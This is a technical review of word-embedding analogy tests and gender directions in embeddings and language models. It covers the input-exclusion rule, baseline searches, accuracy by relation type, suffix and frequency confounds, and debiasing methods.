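Nissim and colleagues report that the formulas usually returned the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king", and sometimes the third, as in "short is to shorter as new is to new". In both examples, the formula returned an input word without making the required change in sex or degree. Schluter found that 99% of the input words returned on the Google questions were mistakes of this kind.

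The multiplicative formula loses less accuracy, perhaps because, as in the worked example, king's perfect similarity to itself counts only as a factor of 1, while the ratio of similarity to woman over similarity to man is more than three times as high for queen as for king. But the formula's successes are weaker evidence for a constant difference vector, because it does not add vectors.

Schluter's results also change with the number of dimensions. On the Google questions, GloVe vectors of 50, 100 and 300 dimensions scored 46%, 63% and 72% with the usual rule, and 30%, 33% and 19% under the stricter scoring without it. The 300-dimensional vectors may have scored lowest without the rule because extra dimensions can hold more information specific to each word, which makes difference vectors less parallel.

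Allowing the input words as answers lowers accuracy because it puts king at the top of the list, but it does not reorder the words below it. In the BATS results of Rogers and colleagues, the additive formula had the right word among its first five answers for 44% of questions with the rule excluding input words and 43% without it. The experiment refutes the claim that the sum lands closest to queen, but it does not show whether the difference vector affected queen's place among the other words. Testing that requires a search that leaves the difference vector out.

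### Searches without the difference vector

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran such searches on the Google questions. The vectors came from three versions of word2vec that were trained on web pages and Wikipedia and differed in how many words on either side counted as context. In the king example, one baseline returned the nearest neighbor of king. Another ignored man and returned the word closest to king + woman. A third reversed the sign of the difference vector, giving king + man − woman. All three kept the rule about input words.

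| Context words on each side | Full additive formula | king + woman | king alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

With five context words, the nearest neighbor alone scored two-fifths as high as the full formula. The proportion was far higher for plurals such as banana/bananas, where the nearest neighbor was correct 70% of the time and reversing the sign of the offset still gave the correct answer 45% of the time. When Linzen tried the formula without the rule excluding the input words, it returned the counterpart of king in 93% of cases and that of woman in another 5%, leaving at most 2% for correct answers.

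Linzen then reversed the questions, for example by asking for the capital of a country instead of the country of a capital. This changes only the sign of the difference vector, so a test of consistent differences should give the same score both ways. Accuracy fell by 0.11 on average, and from 0.90 to 0.53 for the best-known capitals. Across relations, the changes correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbor baseline, which suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from how crowded the words are around the starting point.

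The full formula still beat these baselines in every category, often by a wide margin, so the difference vector does contribute. The version with two context words had the lowest overall score but the largest lead over the baselines, so it gave the best evidence of consistent differences. A version can therefore score higher on the analogy test even when the differences within its word pairs are less consistent.

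Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by the cosine between the starting word and the correct answer. With GloVe vectors and the usual rule, the additive formula was right 1% of the time when this cosine was below 0.1, 17% between 0.4 and 0.5, and 77% between 0.7 and 0.8. If every pair of a relation had the same difference vector, accuracy would not depend on this cosine. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cosine from that of the type of relation, because the closest pairs tend to be forms of one word, such as student/students.

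In a smaller experiment that avoids this problem, they kept the starting word "marry" and the target "remarry" fixed and changed only the example pair. Of ten pairs with the prefix re-, only apply/reapply led to "remarry". Acquire/reacquire gave "fiancée", tell/retell gave "betrothed", and appear/reappear gave "marries". Since the distance from "marry" to "remarry" never changed, the failures must come from the example pairs, whose difference vectors contain something besides the meaning of re-. Ten pairs with one prefix are a small sample, but they show directly how large the pair-specific part of a difference vector can be.

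The familiar diagrams with parallel arrows add little to this evidence. They usually show the vectors along only their first two principal components. Schluter points out that if a diagram includes only two groups, such as countries and capitals, and each group forms a cluster, the lines between the clusters will look roughly parallel whether or not the individual countries and capitals match up.

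### Programmer and homemaker

The rule against returning input words matters most when the natural answer is one of those words. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues made "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" a standard example of sexism in word embeddings. Nissim and colleagues repeated the search with the input words allowed and got "computer programmer". For "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", the additive formula gave "gynecologist" with the rule and "doctor" without it. Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to fault an embedding for not returning a word that the software had ruled out.

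The answer "gynecologist" is also ambiguous. It may reflect the sex of the doctor or of the patients, because woman − man contains whatever distinguishes the contexts of the two words. Nissim and colleagues note that "man is to doctor as dog is to ?" gives "veterinarian" even when the input words are allowed as answers. That answer clearly reflects the patients, and it suggests that a large enough difference vector can move the sum away from its starting point, "doctor".

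Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the homemaker answer comes from word similarity. The closer the vectors for man and woman are, the closer programmer − man + woman is to programmer, so the search returns one of programmer's neighbors. Computer programmer and homemaker have a cosine of 0.50, which is high for two unrelated jobs. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is noise, since neither word is common.

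They tested the argument by using man and woman on pairs that have nothing to do with sex. "Man is to apple as woman is to ?" returned "apples". Across 550 pairs from the Google set, such as apple/apples, the same procedure found the second word 22% of the time. For plurals the rate was 76%, close to the 70% Linzen obtained with no difference vector. The answer to an analogy that uses man and woman may therefore have nothing to do with sex.

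This is a good argument against reading the analogy as a measurement of bias, but it does not fully explain why the answer is homemaker. A cosine of 0.50 makes homemaker a candidate, but other technical jobs are presumably at least as close to computer programmer. If so, something in woman − man moved homemaker ahead of them. Linzen's baseline would help settle this. If homemaker were also the nearest neighbor of computer programmer alone, the difference vector would have contributed nothing to the answer.

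Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a formula that compares difference vectors directly. To complete "man is to woman as doctor is to x", it scores each candidate x by cos(man − woman, doctor − x) if x lies within a distance δ of doctor. Nissim and colleagues varied δ and the size of the vocabulary. With the original settings, δ = 1 and the 50,000 most frequent words, the answer was "midwife". With the same vocabulary, it was "doctors" for δ = 0.8, "nurse" for 0.9 and "woman" for 1.2. With δ = 1 and the full vocabulary, it was "gynecologist". An answer that varies this much with arbitrary settings is poor evidence of any particular relation between the words.

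### The regularity that remains

The king and queen demonstration does not prove that embeddings have a clean gender direction, since queen is the closest word to king − man + woman only when the rule excludes king. An exact match would not prove it either, because man and woman could differ in a confound, such as rarity, in the same way that king and queen do.

The test under changed rules leaves open whether a weaker regularity exists, but more direct measurements indicate one. Zhang and colleagues compared the difference vectors of ten gender pairs, including she/he, woman/man and mother/father, and found an average cosine of 0.5. Differences between random words averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The gender pairs therefore have much in common, although 0.5 is only at the threshold for passing the test without the rule when the two words in each pair are the same distance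 apart. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) explores such measures as a replacement for the test.

Rogers and colleagues also tried LRCos, a method that uses no difference vector. It trains a classifier on example words such as sister, wife and woman, then looks for a word that the classifier accepts and that is close to king. On BATS it got 44% right with the rule and 45% without it, because the classifier can reject king without the rule. This shows that the vectors contain information that the additive formula misses. That information may not be only about sex, because the example words may share other properties, such as a suffix.

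There is some evidence that parallel differences also matter to people's judgments. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had people rate 4,048 analogies completed by humans or by six language models. When the human and model answers to a question differed, the one with more parallel difference vectors in GloVe tended to get the higher rating. The standardized effect was modest, about 0.2 after adjustment for word frequency and similarity to the third word. Similarity to the third word still predicted which answers people and models gave better overall than parallel differences did. When measured inside four of the language models instead of in GloVe, parallel differences predicted the ratings much less well, with effects between 0.03 and 0.09.

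Results on analogies inside language models depend heavily on which vectors researchers use. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) fed single words to several models and took the final internal state as the word's vector. On BATS, with the usual rule, the additive formula got about 5% right for LLaMA-3, Mistral and OLMo, compared with 35% for GloVe. For inflections such as plurals and verb endings, these three models did slightly better with a baseline that returned the nearest neighbor of one input word (10% compared with 8% for the additive formula in LLaMA-3). A model uses its final state mainly to predict the next token, so that state may represent the current word's meaning poorly.

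Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing from 47% to 80% by filtering its internal states. They passed the states through the weights of 80 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, chosen because they copy a word's meaning and not its spelling. Feucht and colleagues suggest that information unrelated to meaning interferes with arithmetic on the raw states. They allowed the input words as answers, and many of the remaining errors on grammatical questions were input words. However, their search was easier than in the older tests because it considered only the words in each task's own list instead of the whole vocabulary.

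## Accuracy by type of relation and the role of morphology

Accuracy on the analogy test varies widely between relations, which an average score doesn't show. Vector arithmetic does well on pairs like student/students, much worse on pairs like actor/actress, and very badly on pairs like car/engine. A plural adds an ending but barely changes the meaning, so difference vectors may reflect the form of words more than their meaning. If so, when a male/female direction is built partly from words ending in -ess, some of its consistency could come from the suffix.

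### The Bigger Analogy Test Set

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, introduced BATS to allow comparisons of this kind. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided equally among four groups:

- Inflection covers the grammatical forms of one word, such as follow/followed.
- Derivation covers new words made with a prefix or suffix, such as able/unable and provide/provider.
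- Lexical relations include synonyms, opposites, and things and their parts.
- Encyclopedic relations depend on facts about the world, such as capitals and animal sounds. Male/female is in this group.

The newer set's inflection and derivation pairs exclude words that a standard dictionary database lists under more than one part of speech. The older Google set includes pairs such as walk/walks, which can be nouns or verbs.

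The same GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google questions but only 28.5% on the BATS questions. Lee and colleagues' survey puts the first figure at 75%. The Google set is easier partly because nine of its 14 relations are grammatical and country/capital pairs make up 57% of the questions in the other five.

Gladkova and colleagues give exact scores by relation for another static embedding, which they made by compressing a table of PMI values. With a context window of three words, its average accuracy was 45% for inflection, 10% for derivation, 11% for lexical relations and 20% for encyclopedic ones. The pattern of easy and hard relations was the same for GloVe.

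A simple contrast between form and meaning does not explain these averages. All the pairs in a derivation list differ by the same prefix or suffix, yet accuracy was as low for derivation as for the lexical relations. It was 13% for un-, 2% for -er and 0% for -less. Country/capital, whose words share no ending, had the highest accuracy of all 40 relations, at 77%. Without that list, the encyclopedic average would be 13%. Accuracy for male/female was 25%.

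Word frequency explains some of this, since many words ending in -less are rare. But Gladkova and colleagues note that the -er and male/female lists have similar frequencies, and their scores differ widely. A better explanation is that this embedding, like word2vec and GloVe, learns one vector per whole word, without using its spelling. A shared suffix can affect the vectors only if words with that suffix also occur in similar contexts.

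### Sorting the difference vectors

Accuracy on the analogy test is also higher for words that are already close neighbors, as singulars and plurals usually are. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by working with the difference vectors themselves. They collected 12,458 word pairs for 15 relations and clustered the difference vectors without using the relation labels. They then computed an entropy for each relation, which is 0 if all its pairs fall in one cluster and rises as the pairs spread across more clusters.

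| Relation | Example | Entropy, word2vec | Entropy, HLBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| third-person verb | accept/accepts | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| plural | year/years | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| past tense | know/knew | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| verb to noun | approve/approval | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| prefix re- | vote/revote | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| whole to part | airplane/cockpit | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| category to member | animal/dog | 0.44 | 0.43 |
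| cause or purpose | cook/eat | 0.47 | 0.56 |

In word2vec, inflections form tight clusters, semantic relations scatter, and derivation falls in between. The past-tense list includes irregular verbs such as know/knew, so tight clustering does not require a shared ending. The clustering also depends on the embedding. In HLBL, an older model trained on 37 million words, compared with 100 billion for word2vec, third-person verbs scatter more than category pairs.

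*Analogies minus analogy test* reports a similar ordering of relation types, using a score that compares a relation's true pairs with random pairings of the same words. By this measure, word2vec and GloVe represent derivation more consistently than encyclopedic relations. The paper suggests that high analogy scores on encyclopedic relations probably arise because words of the same category cluster together, the effect Schluter pointed out in diagrams of countries and capitals.

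One cluster also contained a clear systematic confound. Most of the collective nouns in the data refer to groups of animals, as in army/ants, and the algorithm put pairs such as ambush/tigers into a mixed cluster in which the second word was an animal. The average of such a list would point partly toward animals.

Vylomova and colleagues next trained a linear classifier to assign difference vectors to nine relations. It reached an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.97. But when they added random word pairs to the test, classifiers for the individual relations accepted have/works as a third-person pair and turn/took as a past-tense pair. These classifiers responded to the change in grammatical form, whether or not the two words were forms of the same verb. Adding reversed and mismatched pairs to the training data as negative examples raised precision for third-person verbs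 from 0.75 to 0.93. For wholes and parts, where the first classifier had accepted unrelated nouns such as series/radio, precision rose from 0.13 to 0.95.

### Why inflections are consistent

The usage equation for word2vec explains most of this pattern. Under that equation, a difference vector depends on which words occur more often near one word of the pair than near the other. Suppose "she" is 20 times as likely near "accepts" as near "accept", and "to" is a tenth as likely. The difference vector's dot product with the context vector of "she" is then log 20, or 3.0, and its dot product with that of "to" is log 0.1, or −2.3. The values for "adds" and "add" will be similar, because the same grammatical change applies to every English verb. Words related to the verb's meaning, such as "offer" for "accept", are about equally common near both forms, so their dot products are near zero.

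Going from "car" to "engine" changes the subject matter, so "parked" becomes less likely to appear nearby and "diesel" more likely. Going from "airplane" to "cockpit" changes a different set of context words. Vylomova and colleagues found that their whole/part pairs split into separate clusters for weapons, dwellings and vehicles. Country/capital pairs are more like inflections, because Athens and Greece share much of their subject matter, and words such as "mayor" presumably separate the city from the country in most pairs.

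Derivation combines a regular grammatical change with an irregular change of meaning. Vylomova and colleagues give the example of union/reunion, where "union" occurs mostly in texts about trade unions and "reunion" in texts about social gatherings. Similarly, "entry" often concerns competitions or schools, while "reentry" concerns space travel.

The same reasoning applies to the unembedding vectors of a language model. After "she", the model has to give "accepts" a higher probability than "accept", and "adds" a higher probability than "add". Under the softmax rule, only the difference vectors can produce these gaps in probability. Many texts require the same choice for every verb, which pushes the difference vectors toward a common direction, but few require a comparable choice for all pairs of wholes and parts.

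Difference vectors capture some semantic relations but not others. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, used 665 people's ratings of how similar the relation in one word pair was to the relation in another. The pairs came from ten types of semantic relation, none of them inflectional. Cosines between difference vectors in word2vec and GloVe predicted the ratings best for relations such as soldier/gun. They did not predict the ratings at all for similar words (car/auto), contrasts (old/young) and attributes that something lacks (fire/cold).

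A second experiment by Chen and colleagues found that the order of the pairs affects people's ratings. The average rating was 4.76 out of 7 when angry/smile came before exhausted/run, but 2.36 in the opposite order. Of 500 comparisons, 77 differed significantly between the two orders, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that a word pair can have several relations and that people look in the second pair for the relation they noticed in the first. The cosine between two difference vectors is the same in either order, and each vector includes every difference between its two words. Someone who reads actor/actress in a list of gender pairs can ignore the suffix, but subtracting the word vectors keeps whatever the suffix contributes.

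### Spelling in language models

Because tokens can be pieces of words, language models have more direct access to prefixes and suffixes than word2vec does. Freestone and Karmaker Santu (2024), in *Word Embeddings Revisited*, ran BATS on LLaMA-2-7B and several embedding models, including OpenAI's ADA-002, Google's Gecko and Meta's older LASER. The table compares their scores using the additive formula with those of the PMI embedding.

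| Vectors | Source | Inflection | Derivation | Lexical | Encyclopedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI embedding | Gladkova and colleagues | 45% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Freestone and Karmaker Santu | 23% | 27% | 2% | 6% |
| LASER | Freestone and Karmaker Santu | 43% | 43% | 2% | 2% |
| Gecko | Freestone and Karmaker Santu | 74% | 61% | 12% | 12% |
| ADA-002 | Freestone and Karmaker Santu | 76% | 68% | 10% | 12% |

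With ADA-002, derivation is about as easy as inflection, while the semantic relations are no easier than in the earlier study. Access to spelling is a more likely reason than better vectors overall, because ADA-002's encyclopedic score is lower than the PMI embedding's. The two studies searched different vocabularies, which could explain small differences between their scores but probably not the rise in derivation from 10% to 68%.

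FastText, a static embedding that also uses sequences of letters, shows a similar gain. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) compares it with word2vec on BATS using LRCos, the classifier-based method. FastText scored 80% on derivation, compared with 44% for word2vec, 97% compared with 88% on inflection, and 78% compared with 68% on male/female. The male/female gain could come from suffixes such as -ess or from differences in training text.

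Spelling is related less simply to difference vectors inside a language model. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) turned BATS pairs into prompts for GPT-J and Llama-7B. They tried to predict a model's final internal state from its middle-layer state for the first word of the pair. In GPT-J, multiplying the middle-layer state by a fixed matrix for each relation reproduced the model's answer 90% of the time for 14 inflections and derivations, but 40% of the time for other relations. Adding a fixed vector, as the analogy formula does, failed on inflection and derivation but did better on the colors of things, with 45% in Llama-7B.

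This seems to reverse the pattern in static embeddings, but the task is different. A fixed vector can make all color words more likely, and a few colors cover many objects, whereas each noun has its own plural. Xia and Kalita's vectors also have to map a word's representation from one layer to another, while Park and colleagues compared difference vectors within a single space. Xia and Kalita's result is a reason not to assume that a direction for an inflection will work across layers, but it does not refute the finding that the unembedding vectors have such directions.

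Feucht and colleagues come closest to separating form from meaning. They made their meaning filter from 80 of LLaMA-2-7B's attention heads, and a token filter, which captures spelling, from 80 heads that copy exact tokens. An earlier paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), identified both types of head. The meaning filter gave the best results for capitals and for family pairs such as uncle/aunt, while the token filter did best on grammatical changes such as code/coding. Noun plurals worked with either filter, but verb forms such as search/searches worked only with the token filter, possibly because the ending mostly marks agreement with the subject.

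This is good evidence that LLaMA-2 has a male/female regularity that does not depend mainly on spelling. However, the separation is only partial, because neither filter removes any dimension completely. Feucht and colleagues could reduce each filter to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions without losing accuracy, but the two sets of 256 may overlap.

Some overlap may be unavoidable because form and meaning are correlated in language. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) reports that word embeddings predict the initial sounds of Polish words surprisingly well, along with properties of their prefixes. *Perturbation* (2026) finds that the language model RoBERTa-large distinguishes the -er of "teacher" from the -er of "taller", so the same letters can have different representations. A model may therefore represent -ess partly as a sign of female sex. If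 so, some of what the suffix adds to a male/female direction is part of the concept rather than a confound.

### The concepts in the LLaMA-2 experiment

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, of which 15 are inflections or affixes (16 if pronoun/possessive is included). Those 15 account for 353 of the 641 word pairs. A common direction is least surprising for these relations, because grammar changes the contexts of every pair in nearly the same way. Success on them supports the claim that LLaMA-2 represents grammatical contrasts as directions, but provides little evidence about concepts such as honesty or political bias.

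Five concepts remain after removing those based on affixes, pronouns, languages, capitalization and frequency: small/big, thing/color, thing/part, country/capital and male/female. Together they have 80 pairs. Thing/part failed, which fits the older results, including the PMI embedding's 3% on wholes and parts. The success of thing/color and country/capital may depend on the words' categories. All the second words in thing/color are colors, so the difference vectors would probably share a direction even if the list paired "ant" with "green" instead of "black".

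### Suffixed and unsuffixed gender pairs

That leaves male/female as an important test of meaning, and at least one of its 11 pairs, actor/actress, differs by a suffix. Prince/princess would have been another, but LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens. Man/woman and king/queen have no such suffix.

Suppose that four of the 11 pairs have the suffix, and that it adds a vector perpendicular to the sex vector and of the same length. The average then contains 4/11, or 0.36, of the suffix vector, which turns the direction by about 20 degrees. In the leave-one-out test, ignoring differences specific to each pair, the projection would be 1.25 for a suffixed pair and 0.93 for an unsuffixed one. A similar gap in the existing results would be a warning sign, although suffixed pairs could also project further because their difference vectors are longer for some other reason.

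A more direct test is to estimate one direction from unsuffixed pairs, such as man/woman, king/queen and uncle/aunt, and another from suffixed pairs, such as actor/actress, waiter/waitress and host/hostess. With such short lists, the cosine between the two directions would be well below 1 even if the suffix had no effect, so the baseline should be the cosine between directions estimated from random splits of the combined list. If splitting by suffix gives a clearly lower cosine than random splits, the two kinds of pair differ systematically.

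The suffix might still not be the cause of the difference in accuracy, because most suffixed pairs name occupations or titles, many unsuffixed ones name relatives, and words in -ess tend to be rare. Widow/widower and bride/bridegroom can help test this because the male word is built from the female word. A direction that partly represents "derived from a simpler word" should fit these pairs poorly, while one that represents only sex should fit them as well as any others.

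The filters of Feucht and colleagues could also help explain why the two directions differ. If the meaning filter brings them closer together and the token filter does not, the difference probably came from word form. If they remain far apart after the meaning filter, the cause is more likely a difference in meaning, such as that between occupations and relatives.

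## Retraining experiments and vocabulary measurements on word frequency

Words for women are often rarer than the matching words for men, so a male/female direction may partly represent how common a word is. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted such words in the English Wikipedia of 2021:

| Pair | Male word | Female word | Male count divided by female count |
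|---|---|---|---|
| he/she | 11,815,189 | 3,517,570 | 3.4 |
| man/woman | 443,881 | 236,954 | 1.9 |
| son/daughter | 541,828 | 294,043 | 1.8 |
| brother/sister | 287,544 | 179,511 | 1.6 |
| boy/girl | 124,326 | 141,616 | 0.9 |
| male/female | 181,471 | 282,159 | 0.6 |

Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the male word is about 1.5 times as common as the female one. The female word is more common in boy/girl and male/female, which reduces the average difference. Frequency is therefore a systematic confound in this list, though a smaller one than in he/she alone.

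The imbalance matters only if word vectors encode frequency. A correlation between the vectors and frequency is weak evidence that they do, because common words also differ from rare ones in meaning and grammar. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that frequency influences language models' token vectors throughout training, but its method cannot separate frequency from some of the other factors it tests. Retraining on altered text can separate them, because the experimenter changes how often a word occurs while keeping its contexts nearly the same.

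### Changing the frequency of one word

Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, replaced words with invented ones that had the same contexts but very different frequencies. For example, they replaced about half the occurrences of "squad" in Wikipedia with SQUAD_1, a quarter with SQUAD_2, an eighth with SQUAD_3 and so on, choosing at random each time. They did this to eight randomly chosen words and "the", then trained word2vec on the modified text.

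The more frequent versions of a word had longer vectors. Direction also changed with frequency, as the cosine between THE_1 and the other versions of "the" fell steadily as they became rarer. If word2vec fitted co-occurrence statistics perfectly, all versions of a word would have the same vector. A likely reason for the differences is that training adjusts a rare word's vector fewer times, so it ends up in a different position.

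This is good evidence that frequency itself affects word vectors. However, because the comparison is between versions of one word, it does not show whether frequency moves all words in the same direction, which is necessary for the effect to remain after averaging. Wilson and Schakel also switched off subsampling, a standard step that skips many occurrences of very common words, to see the effect of frequency more clearly, so the effect may be smaller in word2vec vectors trained in the usual way.

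Wang, Lin and colleagues later measured the effect on gender pairs in *Double-Hard Debias* (2020). They trained GloVe on a billion words of English and computed the difference vectors of ten pairs, such as she/he and daughter/son. They then trained GloVe again with every sentence containing "boy" sampled twice. The length of the boy/girl difference vector changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man/woman. Its cosines with the other gender pairs also changed more than the cosines among those pairs did. Repeating the experiment with "daughter" gave a similar result.

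The 1.8% is a rough measure of how much a difference vector changes from retraining GloVe alone, so the effect of doubling "boy" is real but modest. Part of the effect may not come from the frequency of "boy", because sentences about boys often mention girls. Sampling those sentences twice also makes "girl" more common and gives extra weight to contexts in which the two words occur together. Wilson and Schakel's random replacement avoids this problem because it leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

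### Removing a principal component

If frequency lies mostly along a few directions, one can subtract those directions from every word vector before estimating a concept. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed a simple way to do this. They subtract the average of all word vectors, μ, find the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on of what remains, and remove the top D of them:

$$v'(w) = v(w) - \mu - \sum_{i=1}^{D} (u_i\cdot v(w))\,u_i$$

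As a rule of thumb, D, the number of components removed, is about a hundredth of the number of dimensions. Mu and Viswanath removed three components from word2vec and two from GloVe. Their plots show that the top two components vary with word frequency.

Subtracting one word vector from another cancels μ. It also cancels any component along u₁ that the two words have in equal amounts, but a difference in frequency would remain unless the top components were removed. Mu and Viswanath suggest that this partial cancellation is why their method raised analogy accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.3 points on word similarity tests. The method also removes everything else along the top components, including any part of the intended concept.

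Wang and colleagues remove a single component, and they choose it by its effect on gender. Their starting point is Hard Debias, a 2016 method by Bolukbasi and colleagues. It estimates a gender direction from the ten pairs and subtracts it from words that should be neutral, such as "doctor". Wang and colleagues add a step before this:

1. They select the 500 most male and 500 most female words, according to the original gender direction and leaving out words that are gendered by definition.
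2. They remove one principal component from the vectors, apply Hard Debias and sort the 1,000 words into two clusters.
3. They measure how well the clusters match the original male and female groups. A match of 50% is what chance would give.
4. They repeat this for each component and permanently remove the one that gives the lowest match.

This was the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec. The table shows how well the clusters matched the original groups for the 100, 500 and 1,000 words most biased toward each sex.

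| Vectors | Treatment | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GloVe | Hard Debias | 59% | 62% | 68% |
| GloVe | component removed first | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| word2vec | none | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| word2vec | Hard Debias | 80% | 74% | 80% |
| word2vec | component removed first | 71% | 52% | 57% |

The method also reduced bias in deciding which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe vectors, a system scored 29 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on matching sentences that contradict them. Hard Debias reduced the gap to 20 points, a stronger version that also treats gendered words reduced it to 10, and the new method reduced it to 8. But the extra step made almost no difference on a standard association test. The effect size for associating male names with careers and female names with family was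 1.81 before debiasing, 1.55 after Hard Debias and 1.53 after the new method.

These gains do not prove that the removed component represents frequency, because the procedure does not use word counts to choose it. The procedure would select any direction whose removal makes male and female words harder to tell apart. For word2vec, it removes the eighth component, which is not one of the two in which Mu and Viswanath saw frequency. The choice also makes the clustering results in the table look better, since Wang and colleagues picked the component that gave the lowest match on nearly the same test.

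The algorithm computes the components from the whole vocabulary, but the accompanying text describes computing them from the 1,000 biased words. Half of those words are strongly male and half strongly female, so one of their leading components would probably be gender, and removing it would reduce the match for a reason unrelated to frequency. A simple check would be to correlate the words' values on the removed component with the logarithm of their counts. A stronger check would be to take a frequency direction from invented words like SQUAD_1 and SQUAD_5 and see whether removing it gives the same gains.

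### Gender scores in shuffled text

Researchers who study stereotypes in text often score a word by its average cosine with a list of female words minus its average cosine with a list of male words. If the hats denote vectors rescaled to length one, and A and B are the female and male lists, the score is

$$\hat x\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\hat a-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\hat b\Big)$$

If the lists are the same length, the expression in brackets is the mean difference vector of the male/female pairs. The score is therefore the word's projection onto a concept direction, and any frequency information in that direction will affect the scores of ordinary words.

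Valentini and colleagues looked for such an effect with eight words in each list. In a widely used set of GloVe vectors, the most frequent 3,000 or so words scored male on average and rarer words scored female. The researchers measured the size of the effect by dividing the mean score of words of similar frequency by the standard deviation of those scores. The effects were large by the usual convention (0.8 or more) for the frequent words and medium to large for the rare ones. In word2vec, only the 100 most frequent words shifted strongly toward male.

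Common words might score male because they really do occur in more masculine contexts in English. To test this, the researchers shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, so that each word kept its frequency but lost its contexts, and trained new vectors. They did this five times and averaged the results. Nothing in a shuffled text connects "nurse" with women or "soldier" with men, yet words that occurred more than about 10,000 times still scored male, with large effects in both GloVe and word2vec. Rare words still scored female in GloVe. The effect sizes are divided by a measure of random variation, which averaging reduces, so averaging five runs makes the effects look larger. But it can't create a consistent trend from common to rare words.

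A score computed directly from co-occurrence counts compares how often a word occurs near the female words and near the male words, relative to how common each group is. This score showed no clear trend with word frequency, which fits the usage equation for word2vec, where the frequencies of individual words cancel. The distortion must therefore come from how the training procedures fit the counts.

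Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, lowered the frequency of "he" in the pair she/he by deleting random sentences that contained it. They reduced its count from about 12 million to one million, 100,000 or 10,000, and retrained GloVe, word2vec and FastText each time. The count of "she" fell by only about 7%. They then scored 4,384 English words by their cosine similarity with "she" minus that with "he".

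The effect was largest in GloVe, where common words moved toward whichever pronoun was more common and rare words toward the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as female, and as more female than "hostess". "Lioness" could also score as more male than "wrestler". In FastText, the average score was female at every word frequency once "he" was rare enough. In word2vec, the effect was mostly confined to common words. The pairs african/european and rich/poor gave similar results, so the effect is not limited to gender.

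Deleting nearly every sentence with "he" also removes many of the contexts in which words such as "battle" appear, which might account for some of the change in their scores. This objection does not apply to shuffled text. Valentini and colleagues tried 78 combinations of training settings on shuffled text, and in all of them the average cosine between two words depended on the words' frequencies.

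Wilson and Schakel left open whether frequency moves different words in the same direction. The results from the shuffled text show that the direction is broadly the same. The top two principal components of the vectors followed frequency closely, and words of similar frequency lay near one another. Averaging pairs in which the female word is rarer will therefore preserve the effect of frequency.

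Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing the two lists so that their average frequencies are similar, or duplicating documents before training until they are. Balancing the lists is more practical for someone who has only a finished model. Leaving out he/she would lower the average ratio in the table of Wikipedia counts from 1.5 to about 1.3.

### Frequency in the output layer

A language model has a stronger reason to represent frequency than word2vec does, because its task is to assign a probability to every token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found one place where this happens. Just before GPT-2 scores the tokens, it rescales its internal state and adds a fixed vector b, called a bias, that it learned in training. If h(x) is the rescaled state for text x, the score of token y is

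$$h(x)\cdot\gamma(y) + b\cdot\gamma(y)$$

The second term is the same for every text. In GPT-2 small, its rank correlation with token frequency was 0.78. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses this term to measure how easily a model generates a token regardless of the prompt. For a word pair such as "king" and "queen", the term becomes b·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), a constant advantage or disadvantage for "queen" that comes entirely from the difference vector.

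Kobayashi and colleagues then deleted the bias b, which made the models predict rare words too often and common words not often enough. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' average predictions and actual word frequencies, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, grew from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the two largest versions of GPT-2. Larger models must therefore store most of their information about frequency elsewhere. LLaMA-2 has no bias of this kind.

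The average internal state can do the same job. The softmax rule implies that, averaged over many texts,

$$\overline{\log P(y\mid x)} = \bar\lambda\cdot\gamma(y) - C$$

where λ̄ is the average of the vectors λ(x) and C is the same for every token. The average log-probability of a token is thus an exact linear function of its unembedding vector. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derived an approximate version for the logarithm of the average probability, which is closer to what people mean by frequency. The two can differ for a word like "queen", which is very likely in a few texts and very unlikely in most.

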